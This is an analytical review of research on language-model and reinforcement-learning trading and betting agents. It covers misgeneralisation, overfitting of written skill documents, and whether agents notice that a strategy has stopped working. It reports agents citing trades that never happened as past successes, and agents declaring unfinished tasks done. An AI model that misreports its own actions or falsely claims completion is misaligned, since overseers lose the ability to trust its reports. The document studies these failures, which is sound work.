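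If bad episodes make up 2% of training in the illustration, an agent that always buys averages 0.7 percentage points less than one with a perfect gate. If training can stop once it is within 0.7 points of the best score, it could produce the agent that always buys. If half of all episodes later turn bad, that agent will lose an average of 16.5% per episode, while the agent with the perfect gate will gain 1%. A developer who selects skill documents by their mean score faces a similar choice, even though the model's weights don't change.

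The theorem shows that this failure is possible, not that it is likely. The policy an agent learns depends on its network, its observations and the order of its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied these influences by training agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned one target, while others learned a first target and then a second. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects in mazes unlike those it had trained on.

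Agents generally relied more on shape than on colour, and their preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for that feature. The agents then learned much less about the new feature than they would have if the targets had no feature in common.

A trading agent could develop in a similar way. It might first learn to buy after price falls in calm markets, then train on data in which news separates the falls worth buying from the rest. Price falls appear in both stages and already predict profit, so the agent may learn little about the news. This is only an analogy, since Brown and Young's agents saw pictures of mazes, which have none of a market's noise. But it suggests that adding crashes at the end of training could work less well than including them from the start.

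One remedy is to stop drawing training situations from a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed *minimax regret* training, in which an adversary looks for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. If the task is to find cheese in a maze, an agent that ignores the cheese will soon meet many mazes in which the cheese has moved. They proved that a policy close enough to the ideal solution can't misgeneralise within the available set of situations. In small grid worlds, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still failed sometimes. Training on conditional value at risk also puts more weight on bad outcomes, but it averages the worst episodes.

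Adversarial training is hard to apply to trading because the developer must be able to generate situations that reveal whether the agent has learned when to use its strategy, and must score them correctly. If a simulator contains only price falls that later reverse, the adversary cannot find a fall where the strategy fails.

### Rewards for being right

A developer can also train the agent on the wrong target, for example by rewarding correct predictions because they are easy to check and less noisy than profits. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) tried this in *The Losing Winner* with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that traded Bitcoin.

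Jang and colleagues trained a model to use each day's prices, trading volume and technical indicators to classify the next day's market as bullish, bearish or consolidating. They first trained it on labelled historical examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for using the right format. The model classified markets more accurately than it had before this training, but earned a lower cumulative return in simulated trading.

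*The Losing Winner* attributes this to a mismatch between the training objective and profit, because the reward didn't account for risk or the size of price moves. That explanation is plausible, and *An Adaptive Multi-Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025) also argues that accuracy and profit are only weakly correlated for Bitcoin, whose returns are asymmetric and prone to extreme moves. But *The Losing Winner* tested one small model on one asset, and a few large price moves can decide a cumulative return. Its experiment shows that better prediction doesn't guarantee better trading, though it is weaker evidence about how often the two diverge.

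Suppose the agent in the illustration is rewarded for correctly labelling each episode as safe or unsafe for buying. Always answering "safe" is right 95% of the time. The imperfect gate labels 90% of the good episodes and 60% of the bad ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 88.5%. Rewarding accuracy penalises a missed gain and a heavy loss equally, so the agent that always trades scores higher, although the gated agent earns more.

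### Conditions that agents do learn

An agent can still learn when to act if the relevant conditions come up often, leave evidence it can observe, and affect its reward.

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built training tasks with all three properties. In one task, a language model manages a warehouse for six days. It sees demand forecasts that may be misleading, but it can use a turn to *probe* a product and reveal its true demand. Then it decides how much to order. Unsold stock carries over to the next day, and the model can't recover lost sales.

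The reward in such tasks compared the model's result with two reference policies. A default policy that trusted the visible numbers and never probed scored 0, and the best possible policy with full information scored 1. The true values were hidden in every episode, so the model constantly practised finding them. Shen and colleagues also did not divide by the standard deviation when normalising advantages. They set scores below 0 to 0, so training treated a result slightly worse than the default the same as a disastrous one.

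Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba, on about 2,200 environments from three families of tasks. Its mean score on five families of optimisation problems, three of which it had not trained on, rose from 0.204 to 0.815. In one example run, the original model wrote that it needed to probe the items, but it began to commit its budget after probing only four of eight, and scored 0. The trained model probed all eight before planning and scored 1. In another example, where each inspection cost money, the original model inspected all 14 options, while the trained model stopped after eight and chose the same option. Shen and colleagues present these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often either model behaves this way.

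Most of the improvement probably came from better planning rather than better probing. When Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden values at the start, the original model's score rose only from 0.204 to 0.231, because it mainly struggled to plan over several periods, even when it knew the values. After training, it scored 0.875 with the values revealed and 0.815 when it had to find them, so it had become fairly good at both planning and probing. Of the eleven task families, the one about when to stop paying for information improved least, from 0.310 to 0.376.

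The trained model also did better than the original in a separate simulation of running online shops for a year. Its average final balance was 3.4 times as high, and it avoided bankruptcy in all five runs, while the original went bankrupt in one of five. The difference in bankruptcies is weak evidence of improvement, because a model with a 20% chance of bankruptcy in each run would still avoid it in all five about a third of the time. All of these results come from a single training run.

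Because a trading agent can't directly test whether prices will keep reverting, it has to infer this from noisy evidence, and it may need memory to do so. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes a project at the firm that tested memory in a simulator built from historical market data. The agent had to buy or sell enough of a stock to reach a target position by the end of the day. Short-term price forecasts helped it decide whether to trade now or wait.

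The first benchmark was a hand-written rule that traded steadily when the forecast was favourable, waited when it was not, and completed the order if time was running out. The interns then trained agents with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses old experience, learned a policy in which small market changes could cause large changes in the orders, probably because it had fitted noise. Starting episodes from random states made it explore more but did not fix this. Proximal Policy Optimization, which learns from fresh data, produced smoother decisions and higher profits.

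The latest observation did not contain everything the agent needed, so the interns added memory to the second algorithm. The agent with memory earned more than every alternative, including the hand-written rule, across a range of forecast accuracies. This is the firm's own account of a simulation, but it supports the idea that agents can learn timing with plenty of practice. Waiting also had a drawback, since the trained agents sometimes failed to reach the target position.

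This agent never had to decide whether its long-term forecast had stopped working, because it was given the target and could choose only when to trade towards it. Favourable and unfavourable moments to trade recur throughout the day, but a lasting failure of mean reversion may appear in only a few training episodes. Memory would help the agent with such a failure only if its recent observations contained signs of the failure and training included enough examples for it to learn what they meant.

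## What happens when an agent's learned trading rules meet changed markets?

A language-model trader can keep what it learns as text, so a tester can save its rules and try them in a different market. Lin and colleagues did this with EvoPathBench, the benchmark with six market families introduced earlier. Each agent carries experience between episodes in either a skill document or a *memory*, which holds notes about past episodes.

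The learned rules usually helped less when a test episode was a different kind from those the agent had learned from, and some made the agent perform worse than if it had learned nothing. No method reliably revised its rules after the market reversed.

### How the benchmark works

An agent goes through a *stream* of five learning episodes. After each one, it sees its score and trading record and may update its notes. Lin and colleagues copy the notes before the first episode and after each of the five, then test every copy on held-out episodes. The benchmark has 1,800 streams, 600 of each of these types:

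- An *accumulation* stream has five episodes from one market family. The tests use new episodes from the same family.
- An *interference* stream has two episodes from one family, then three from other families. The tests check whether the later lessons damage what the agent learned first.
- A *reversal* stream has three episodes in which prices follow one relation, then two in which they follow the opposite one.

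Besides drift, mean reversion and jumps, the families include markets with high trading costs, markets where recent orders strongly affect prices, and volatile markets with tight risk limits. A simulator calibrated on data from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, generates the prices. In some streams, the agent's orders do not affect prices. In others, the agent trades against five programmed opponents, and all six traders' orders affect later prices.

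An episode lasts 24 market steps, and the agent makes decisions at steps 0, 8 and 16. It sees past prices, public estimates of the asset's fundamental value, its own account and its risk limits, but not the name of the market family. It may place up to four orders at each decision. In a published example, the agent starts with 10,000 units of currency and 20 units of an asset priced at about 106, so 17% of its account is already invested and remains exposed to price changes even if it places no orders.

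Two language models with fixed weights, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, ran all the agents, so the results are weak evidence about traders that learn by changing their weights. The 24 steps were also too few to show a strategy decaying over months.

### What a score means

The score of an episode is

Y = W_T/W_0 − 1 − 0.01N − 2 × max(0, D − D̄).

W_0 is the account's starting value, and W_T is its final value after the agent sells its remaining position and pays all costs. N is the number of distinct rule violations, such as an order above the size limit. D is the maximum drawdown, and D̄ is the largest drawdown allowed in the episode. The penalty is one percentage point for each violation and two for each point of drawdown beyond the limit.

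In the illustration, suppose the drawdown limit is 20%. A drawdown within the limit carries no extra penalty. An agent that loses 35% exceeds the limit by 15 points, so its score for that episode is −35% − 30% = −65%. Its average score over 100 episodes falls from +0.15% to −1.35%. Even the average would therefore show the agent's failure, provided the test contained enough bad episodes.

Individual episode scores are fractions, so 0.0054 means 0.54%. The summary results use a larger scale. Lin and colleagues don't state the factor, but it is almost certainly 100, which makes a reported gain of 0.763 equal to 0.763 percentage points. If 0.763 were a fraction, the gain would be 76%. In the published example, the agent can hold at most 50 units of the asset, about 44% of its account, so a 76% gain would require the asset to nearly triple in price within 24 steps, when the price typically moves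 by about 0.5% per step. The results below are in percentage points.

### Gains on similar and altered episodes

Lin and colleagues compared nine learning methods against a baseline agent that keeps nothing between episodes. *Similar* episodes change only the price path and its parameters, while *transfer* episodes also change the market's appearance or the agent's opponents. The last column shows the difference between running the agent with and without its notes.

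| Method | What the agent keeps | Gain on similar episodes | Gain on transfer episodes | Effect of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | A document, revised if the mean improves and few cases get worse | 1.597 | 0.537 | 1.238 |
| Trace2Skill | A document that merges several analyses of each episode | 0.822 | 0.293 | 0.450 |
| SkillOpt | A document, revised if the mean improves | 0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 |
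| SkillGrad | Instructions, with a record of recurring mistakes | 0.555 | −0.383 | 0.005 |
| Context | Full records of recent episodes | 0.540 | −0.061 | 0.160 |
| SkillX | A library of plans, procedures and single operations | 0.252 | −0.091 | 0.089 |
| Reflection | Separate lessons from past episodes | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.015 |
| Consolidated Memory | Rules that two episodes support | −0.036 | 0.062 | 0.127 |
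| Single-Evidence Memory | Rules that one episode supports | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 |

SkillOpt and SkillGrad improved performance on similar episodes but reduced it on transfer episodes. Lin and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning the documents had captured details of the learning episodes that did not carry over. SkillBoost, which Lin and colleagues developed themselves, did best on both, but its gain on transfer episodes was only a third as large as on similar ones.

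The last column gives a reason to doubt the smaller differences. Without its document, a SkillOpt agent should trade much like the baseline, so removing the document should roughly cancel the agent's average gain, which is about 0.25 points if similar and transfer episodes count equally. But removing it made almost no difference. The gap between these two estimates is as large as SkillOpt's loss on transfer episodes, so that loss could be due to chance. SkillBoost's two estimates agree better, at about 1.07 and 1.24, which makes its overall gain more credible.

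A transfer loss can also occur in a market where the agent's strategy still applies. If prices still revert but the agent receives the information in a new format, it may misread the market's conditions. The reversal streams test more directly what happens when the conditions the strategy depends on disappear.

The order of the learning episodes mattered too. In a small additional test, Lin and colleagues gave each method the same five episodes in three different orders. SkillOpt finished 5.615 points above the baseline in the original order and 3.852 below it in the reversed order. SkillBoost showed the opposite pattern, finishing 0.205 points below the baseline in the original order and 5.887 above it in the reversed order. These swings are several times larger than the differences between the methods' average gains, so a developer who tries only one order could easily choose the wrong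 method.

### One document, one hundred runs

A language model's output is partly random, so even a fixed document does not produce the same orders every time. To measure this variation, Lin and colleagues took one SkillBoost document that an agent had written after five episodes in trending markets. They ran it 50 times on one similar episode and 50 times on one transfer episode, with the same market path each time.

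With the document, the agent beat the baseline in 43 of 50 runs on the similar episode, and its average over all 50 was 0.817 points above the baseline. In about one run in twenty, it scored at least 1.238 points below the baseline. On the transfer episode, it scored below the baseline in 48 of 50 runs, and its average was 1.860 points below. It also did worse with the document than without it in 45 of those 50 runs, so the document was probably responsible.

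SkillBoost's average gain on transfer episodes was positive, so a reader couldn't tell from the average that this document would fail so consistently. But the 48 failures all happened in one market, so we can't conclude that the document would fail in 96% of altered markets. Nor can we conclude from the 43 successes that it would help in 86% of similar ones. To estimate either share, a tester would need to vary the market path as well.

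No one's orders affected the price path in this stream, so the transfer episode presumably changed how the market appeared to the agent. The agent may therefore have failed at interpretation rather than timing.

### How an agent can credit the wrong strategy

Lin and colleagues published the notes that each method produced in one stream of five trending markets. In every episode, the price was higher at the agent's last decision than at its first. The agents began with 20 units of the asset, so they could profit without trading.

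The Context agent, which rereads the full records of earlier episodes, repeatedly tried to sell some of its holding because the price was above the estimated fundamental value. Its limit prices were slightly too high, so none of its orders went through. It made between 0.07% and 0.54% in each episode because it still held the rising asset. From the third episode on, it justified new sell orders by citing earlier "successful trims" that had never happened.

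The Reflection agent made the same mistake in a stored lesson. It credited a 0.37% gain to selling a small amount, while noting in the same sentence that its turnover was zero. The SkillGrad agent did notice that its orders were not going through, and wrote detailed rules for repricing them. One rule was to offer a lower price when selling in an uptrend, so that the sale would go through. The agent was supposed to reprice only if its view of the market was still valid, but the rules gave it no way to check.

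The SkillBoost agent ended with a rule to sell when the price was at least 2% above fundamental value, buy when it was at least 2% below, and otherwise place no orders. This is a mean-reversion strategy, learned in markets designed to trend. The 2% threshold makes the agent trade less often, but the rule includes no check on whether such gaps tend to close. The buying rule in the illustration has the same weakness. The document did include an instruction to stop trading once the agent's drawdown reached the permitted limit, but by then the agent would already have lost the money.

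These notes show how profit can reinforce a strategy the agent never carried out. A gate learned from such a record would be unreliable because the agent has misunderstood why it made money. The notes come from a single stream run with Kimi-K3, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

### Fewer declines, but larger ones

The interference streams test whether an agent gets worse at one kind of market after learning about others. Lin and colleagues tested each agent on a held-out episode after two lessons from the same market family, then retested it on that episode after three lessons from other families.

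| Change between the two tests | Baseline | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the score fell | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Average fall in those cases | 3.113 | 5.631 | 3.414 |
| Average of the worst 10% of falls | 7.461 | 12.666 | 5.799 |
| Average change, counting rises and falls | −0.082 | −0.721 | +0.863 |

SkillOpt's score fell less often than that of the baseline agent, which had no notes, but its declines were much larger, and its score fell on average. A developer who counted only how often scores fell would miss this and conclude that SkillOpt retained its abilities slightly better than the baseline.

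The baseline keeps nothing between episodes, so it cannot forget. Yet when it repeated an identical episode, its score fell in almost a quarter of the cases, sometimes severely, because the model traded differently the second time. A fall of several points in any one case is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. Only the amount by which SkillOpt's falls exceed the baseline's can be due to SkillOpt's learning. In the worst 10% of cases, that excess was about 5.2 points.

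The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Multiplying the share of falls by their average size should give the average decline across all cases, which is 0.73 for the baseline and 1.17 for SkillOpt. Lin and colleagues report 0.926 and 1.454, perhaps because they averaged over models or market families differently. SkillOpt's average decline is about 60% larger on either calculation.

These scores include penalties, so a large fall in score doesn't necessarily mean an equally large trading loss. It is also impossible to tell from the scores alone which part of the agent's knowledge suffered. The later lessons might have replaced the original strategy, or left it intact but led the agent to use it in the wrong market.

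### Choosing which document to keep

SkillOpt and SkillBoost both test a proposed document before saving it. SkillOpt runs the proposed and current documents on internal validation episodes, which are separate from the benchmark's held-out tests, and keeps the document with the higher mean score. SkillBoost also rejects a proposed document if it makes too large a share of those episodes worse. Lin and colleagues examined one decision in a reversal stream, just after the market had changed. The agent had no saved document yet, so the figures below are changes from trading without one.

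| Proposed document | Earlier tasks | New task | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: average two estimates of value, and trade more as the price moves further away | −0.680 | +3.380 | +0.335 |
| B: trade towards fundamental value if the expected gain after the spread exceeds 0.05% | −2.936 | +12.141 | +0.833 |
| C: trade whenever the expected gain after the spread is positive | +5.292 | −8.924 | +1.738 |

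Document C has the highest mean, although it loses 8.924 points on the only task from the new market. Document B comes out ahead if only the two most recent tasks are counted, and it does best on the new task. SkillBoost's full rule rejects all three documents, so the agent continues without one.

The averages imply three earlier tasks and one new one. For C, for example, (3 × 5.292 − 8.924)/4 = 1.738. SkillBoost required that fewer than 25% of the validation tasks get worse. With four tasks, one decline is already 25%, so the rule allowed none. Documents A and B each made one earlier task worse, and C made the new one worse.

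The right choice depends on whether the old market will return. If it won't, an agent should accept lower scores on the old tasks to do better on new ones. If it might, the best document would probably contain rules for both markets and a way to tell which one the agent is in. The selection rules only compare scores on the tasks at hand, so none of them directly tests whether a document includes a way to tell the markets apart.

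Limiting how many episodes get worse can also fail to prevent severe losses. Suppose an agent in the illustration has no document and places no orders, so it scores zero. Under a proposed document, it would buy every fall. The developer tests this on 20 episodes, one of which is bad. The agent gains 2% in 19 episodes and loses 35% in the bad one, so the mean rises by 0.15 points and only 5% of the episodes get worse. The document would pass both selection rules. With the drawdown penalty from EvoPathBench's score, the mean would be −1.35% and the document would fail both. But if the developer tests only four episodes, there is an 81% chance that none of them is bad, in which case the penalty makes no difference.

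Lin and colleagues tested selection more broadly with a generic method for updating skill documents. When the method accepted updates freely, 12.4% of decisions saved a harmful update. Safeguards against regressions cut this to 6.2%, but the share of decisions that missed an improvement rose from zero to 16.5%. With or without the safeguards, validation results agreed with held-out results only about 56% of the time. The safeguards raised the gain on transfer episodes by 1.420 points, mainly because the agent accepted fewer updates.

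Proposing four documents at each step instead of one improved the best available document but lowered the gain on transfer episodes by 1.463 points. With an unreliable validation test, more candidates probably mean more chances to choose one that scored well by luck.

### When the market reverses

The reversal streams most closely resemble a market where the conditions a strategy depends on no longer hold. Lin and colleagues tested each agent on an episode from the new market before the agent had seen any evidence of the change, then again after one and after two learning episodes under the new relation.

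Several methods appeared to adapt, but in different ways. SkillBoost went from 0.283 points below the baseline to 0.383 above it after one episode, then fell back to 0.001 above. SkillOpt started 0.025 above the baseline, dropped to 0.559 below it after the first episode, and rose to 0.439 above it after the second. Single-Evidence Memory improved most overall, by 0.716 points, but it began 0.628 below the baseline and finished only 0.088 above it. Much of its improvement may have been recovery from bad rules it had learned earlier.

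None of these improvements remained statistically significant after a Holm correction. This correction requires stronger evidence when researchers run many comparisons, because some will look significant by chance. The experiment therefore provides no reliable evidence that any of the methods adapts to a reversal, or that one adapts better than another. Adaptation may still be possible, because two episodes give an agent little evidence for revising a rule, and randomness in the agents' trading could hide a modest improvement.

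An agent facing a reversal has to decide whether its old rule was wrong from the start, has stopped working for good, or has failed only in this episode. Deleting the rule makes sense in the first case, but a rule that may work again needs a condition for when to use it. As future work, Lin and colleagues suggest storing each rule with its supporting evidence, its scope and the assumptions it depends on, so that new evidence can change one of these without affecting the others.

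### Skill overfitting outside trading

Written skills can overfit in other kinds of work too. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six methods of producing skills on six benchmarks, including spreadsheet editing, software repair and medical questions. Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 improved performance on the training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, only 5 of those 21 kept all of the improvement, while 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

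In one example, an edit removed the condition for using a skill. A SkillOpt document for biomedical programming originally included an instruction to create a summary file when one was required. A later edit changed this to creating one for every task. Performance rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on the test tasks, though the test sets were so small that this drop is only one or two tasks. The instruction was still useful, but the agent now also followed it on tasks that didn't require the file. The equivalent in trading would be shortening "buy falls only when no news explains them" to "buy falls".

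Piao and colleagues also checked whether another language model could spot bad skills by reading them. The model's ratings of finished skills agreed with the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. It was much worse at predicting the effect of individual edits, with a correlation of 0.39 on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical ones. Reading a rule such as "buy falls" might therefore reveal a missing condition, but a developer still has to test each change.

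SkillOpt can also start to overfit after making real progress. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvoReg*, followed one SkillOpt run on spreadsheets for eight rounds. Accuracy on workbooks with unfamiliar structures peaked at 46.67% in the fourth round and fell to 37.50% by the eighth, while accuracy on familiar ones reached 61.67%. By then the document was 23.6 times its original length. A developer who measured accuracy only on familiar workbooks would have kept training well past the best point.

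To catch such failures, Nie and colleagues propose testing each update on a task the agent could already do, modified to target an assumption in the new text. The update fails the test if the agent can do the modified task with the old document but not with the new one. This checks for a specific way the update could go wrong, whereas SkillBoost counts declines on whatever tasks are in the validation set.

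The evidence for SkillBoost comes mostly from its developers. In *SkillBoost*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared training and test scores for five models on four benchmarks, none of which involved trading. SkillOpt scored lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks in all 20 comparisons, by 0.6 to 26.7 points. SkillBoost's test scores ranged from 3.8 points below its training scores to 2.5 points above them. Some of these gaps may reflect harder test tasks rather than overfitting. On Piao and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks, an agent given no skill scored 15 points lower on the test set than on the training set. But both methods were tested on the same tasks in *SkillBoost*, so the difference between them still counts in SkillBoost's favour.

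Removing SkillBoost's acceptance rule lowered accuracy in all six settings tested. However, the version without the rule also stopped checking candidates on the full set of tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting regressions. In one case, the rule blocked an edit that repaired 20 spreadsheet tasks but broke 23, though a simple comparison of means would also have rejected it.

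The *SkillBoost* paper also describes the acceptance rule for tasks that an agent either passes or fails, where breaking one task counts exactly as much as repairing another. In trading, one bad episode can cancel the profits of many good ones. SkillBoost's large advantage on pass-or-fail tasks is therefore weak evidence that its rule prevents severe trading losses. Its more moderate results on EvoPathBench are more relevant.

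Other work also suggests that the best method depends on the task and the feedback. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found only modest gains from agents that revise their own skills, and agents that kept their earlier abilities did not necessarily adapt well to new tasks. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) reports that its method outperformed SkillOpt and SkillBoost on spreadsheet and banking tasks when it received detailed information about the correct answers. With only pass-or-fail results, its advantage over SkillOpt disappeared on the spreadsheet tasks. A trading agent rarely gets such detail. It sees its profit and later prices, but not whether its reason for trading was correct.

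## Do language-model traders notice when their approach has stopped working?

Language-model traders sometimes notice that their approach has stopped working, but they rarely act on it. In the studies below, several agents worked out why they were losing money and wrote down the reason, but kept trading the same way. A few changed their approach, and one cut its bets to a penny after concluding that it had no advantage.

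An agent may lose money because it has no profitable strategy or because it uses a good one in the wrong market, as the agent in the illustration does. To show that an agent is misusing a good strategy, a researcher must find conditions in which that strategy reliably makes money. Most of these studies found no such conditions, so they are better evidence about whether agents notice that they are losing than about whether agents have learned when to use a strategy.

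### Twenty years of share prices

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* Their testing framework, FINSABER, covers 2004 to 2024. They used it on two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. The agents' developers had tested them on five or six shares for six months.

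Results from such short tests can change greatly when the tests are repeated. FinMem's developers reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues reran the agent over the same period, it gained 19.9% with one OpenAI model and 5.3% with another.

The long test ran over successive windows of the two decades, with new shares chosen for each. These came from companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the stock exchange, because a test on today's famous companies would leave out the failures. With five shares drawn at random per window, buying and holding returned an average of 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%.

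Li and colleagues then sorted the results by calendar year. They called a year rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20% and falling if it lost at least 20%. The table shows the average Sharpe ratios.

| Approach | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

In the remaining, sideways years, buy-and-hold had a ratio of 0.48 and FinAgent's was slightly positive.

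Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones, where they lost heavily. The Sharpe ratio doesn't measure this directly, because an investor who kept half of the account in shares and half in cash all year would have about the same ratio as one who held only shares. A lower ratio therefore suggests that the agent timed its trades badly or traded too much, whatever the size of its positions. FinMem traded a lot, and commissions took a share five to nine times as large as they did for FinAgent.

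Across all years, the agents' drawdowns were smaller than buy-and-hold's. In the random selection, the average maximum drawdown was 24% for FinMem, 28% for FinAgent and 35% for buy-and-hold. Li and colleagues also write that FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in falling years, but by their own figures it did slightly worse.

The evidence on falling markets is also thin. The S&P 500 fell by at least 20% in only one calendar year of the period, 2008, so the right-hand column probably covers only that crisis. The index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022.

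Li and colleagues tested for skill by estimating how much each agent earned beyond what its exposure to the market would explain. FinAgent's best figure was 6.6%, on shares that had recently done well, but chance could easily produce a result that large (p = 0.35). FinMem's figures were negative. FINSABER therefore found poor timing, but no evidence that either agent had learned a profitable strategy and then misapplied it.

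### When the model has already read the ending

A language model learns from text written up to a certain date. If a test uses prices from before that date, the model may have read which companies failed and when the market crashed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have had such knowledge, but argue that it would have helped the agents, which still did worse than simple rules.

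That argument is reasonable for profit but weaker for timing. An agent that vaguely remembers a company's eventual success might hold its shares through a crash it should have avoided. Success would be even harder to interpret. If an agent sold its shares in September 2008, it may have recognised the danger from evidence available at the time, or it may have recalled what happened next. In the second case, it relied on memory to decide when to sell, and it will have no such memory of the next crisis.

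*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid overlap with the models' training data by testing them on a later period. Each of 13 models started with $100,000 in cash and could trade 20 large US shares over the 82 trading days from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Every morning, each model saw prices, recent news and its own holdings, and could ask for more data on particular companies. The researchers ran each model three times and averaged the results.

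All 13 models had smaller maximum drawdowns than buy-and-hold, ranging from 11.2% to 14.9% compared with 15.2% for buy-and-hold. Eight also returned more than buy-and-hold's 0.4%, and the best returned 2.5%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes most models as struggling to beat buy-and-hold.

Chen and colleagues take the smaller drawdowns as evidence that the agents can manage risk, but holding cash is a simpler explanation. The agents began in cash and could keep some of it, whereas the buy-and-hold account invested everything on the first day. An account that always held 74% of its money in these shares would have had a drawdown of about 11.2%, the smallest in the test, without detecting any change in the market. To find evidence of timing, a tester would have to compare each agent with a passive account that holds the same average amount of cash.

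Testing over this period also couldn't identify an agent that fails to notice a lasting change, because share prices fell sharply in early April 2025 but had recovered by the end of June. An agent that kept its shares, or bought more during the fall, would have done well. In the illustration, this period would be one of the 95 good episodes, with a deeper dip than usual.

Running each model three times doesn't solve this, because all three runs used the same prices. The choice of stocks also mattered more than most of the differences between models. Kimi-K2, which ranked first overall, lost 4.6% when it could trade only five stocks and gained 3.2% when it could trade ten.

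### A season of football bets

Betting is a clearer test of whether an agent notices that it has no advantage, because a bookmaker's odds imply a probability for every result. The agent can compare its forecasts with those probabilities after each match, without waiting to see whether it makes a profit.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, gave agents historical football data and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, an agent saw the fixtures and odds, placed its bets and then received the results. It could write programs to forecast matches and update them as the season went on. The benchmark takes its name from the *Kelly criterion*, a formula for the share of an account to stake on each bet:

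f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

Here *p* is the probability of winning and *r* is the profit per pound staked if the bet wins. If *r* is 1 and the agent thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 10% of the account. If the true chance is only 45%, the agent loses an average of 1% of its account on each bet. The formula maximises long-run growth only when the probabilities are right, so cautious bettors stake a fraction of the amount it gives.

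With fair odds, an account that bets in proportion to its beliefs grows at an expected rate of

D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p),

where *p\** is the true set of probabilities, *q* is the set implied by the odds and *p* is the agent's. *D* measures how far the second set is from the first. The account therefore grows only if the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's. In practice they must be closer by enough to overcome the bookmaker's margin, which was about 5.3%.

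Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. *Log loss* measures the error of probability forecasts, so a positive number in the last column means the bookmaker forecast better on the bets the agent placed. These figures replace those from an earlier version of the benchmark, which used three runs per model.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Log loss above the bookmaker's |
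|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average and forecast less accurately than the bookmaker. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 ended in ruin. Five runs through one season are too few to rank the models closely, but enough to show that these agents had no reliable advantage. Their best course was to bet as little as possible. The rules required at least one bet per matchday, but a penny was enough.

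One GPT-5.4 run compared its log loss of 0.974 with the bookmaker's 0.971, concluded that it couldn't beat the odds, and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. The difference is small, but the agent needed good evidence that it was better than the bookmaker to justify larger bets, and it had none.

A Claude Opus 4.6 run corrected itself differently, by rebuilding its forecasting program. On the first matchday, the program gave Burnley, a newly promoted club, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions, while the bookmaker's odds implied 12.5%. The agent staked 28 of its 220 pounds on three bets on the match and lost them all. It then worked out that the program relied too heavily on how often home teams win, and changed it to stay closer to the bookmaker's odds. Its account fell to 135 pounds before recovering to 219.

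Such changes were rare, and only the two strongest models made them. More often, an agent's actions didn't follow from what it had written. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three documents criticising its own forecasts. It correctly identified two faults, a fixed 25% probability for draws and an exaggerated home advantage, but never changed either. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, in its reasoning, but in 7 of the 25 runs the agent wrote code for the formula and never used it when placing bets. In one run, Kimi K2.5 had a correct version of the code, but a garbled command staked 98% of its account on a single match.

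Poor judgement doesn't explain all of this. Agents failed to use the betting tools correctly in 13 runs, and in 8 they declared the task finished while the season was still going. An agent that correctly diagnoses a problem may still not be technically reliable enough to fix it over hundreds of steps, which leaves its account no better off than if it had missed the problem.

In KellyBench, the promoted clubs offer the closest test of whether an agent knows when its strategy applies. A forecast based on past Premier League matches is reliable only if those matches are a good guide to the next one. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, before the data began, and two other clubs had just returned to it. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of handling such clubs. One GLM-5 agent noticed on the first matchday that it had no data on Luton and wrote a rule to skip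 Luton's matches, but it didn't generalise the rule and kept betting on the other two promoted clubs. In several runs, the Opus agent recognised that its forecasts for these clubs were implausible but bet on them anyway, reasoning that it should follow its model.

Agents that kept adapting during the season lost an average of 11.1%, while those that never adapted lost 70.0%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the stronger models adapted more. The best Opus run earned 21.5% without adapting mid-season, mainly because it placed small bets.

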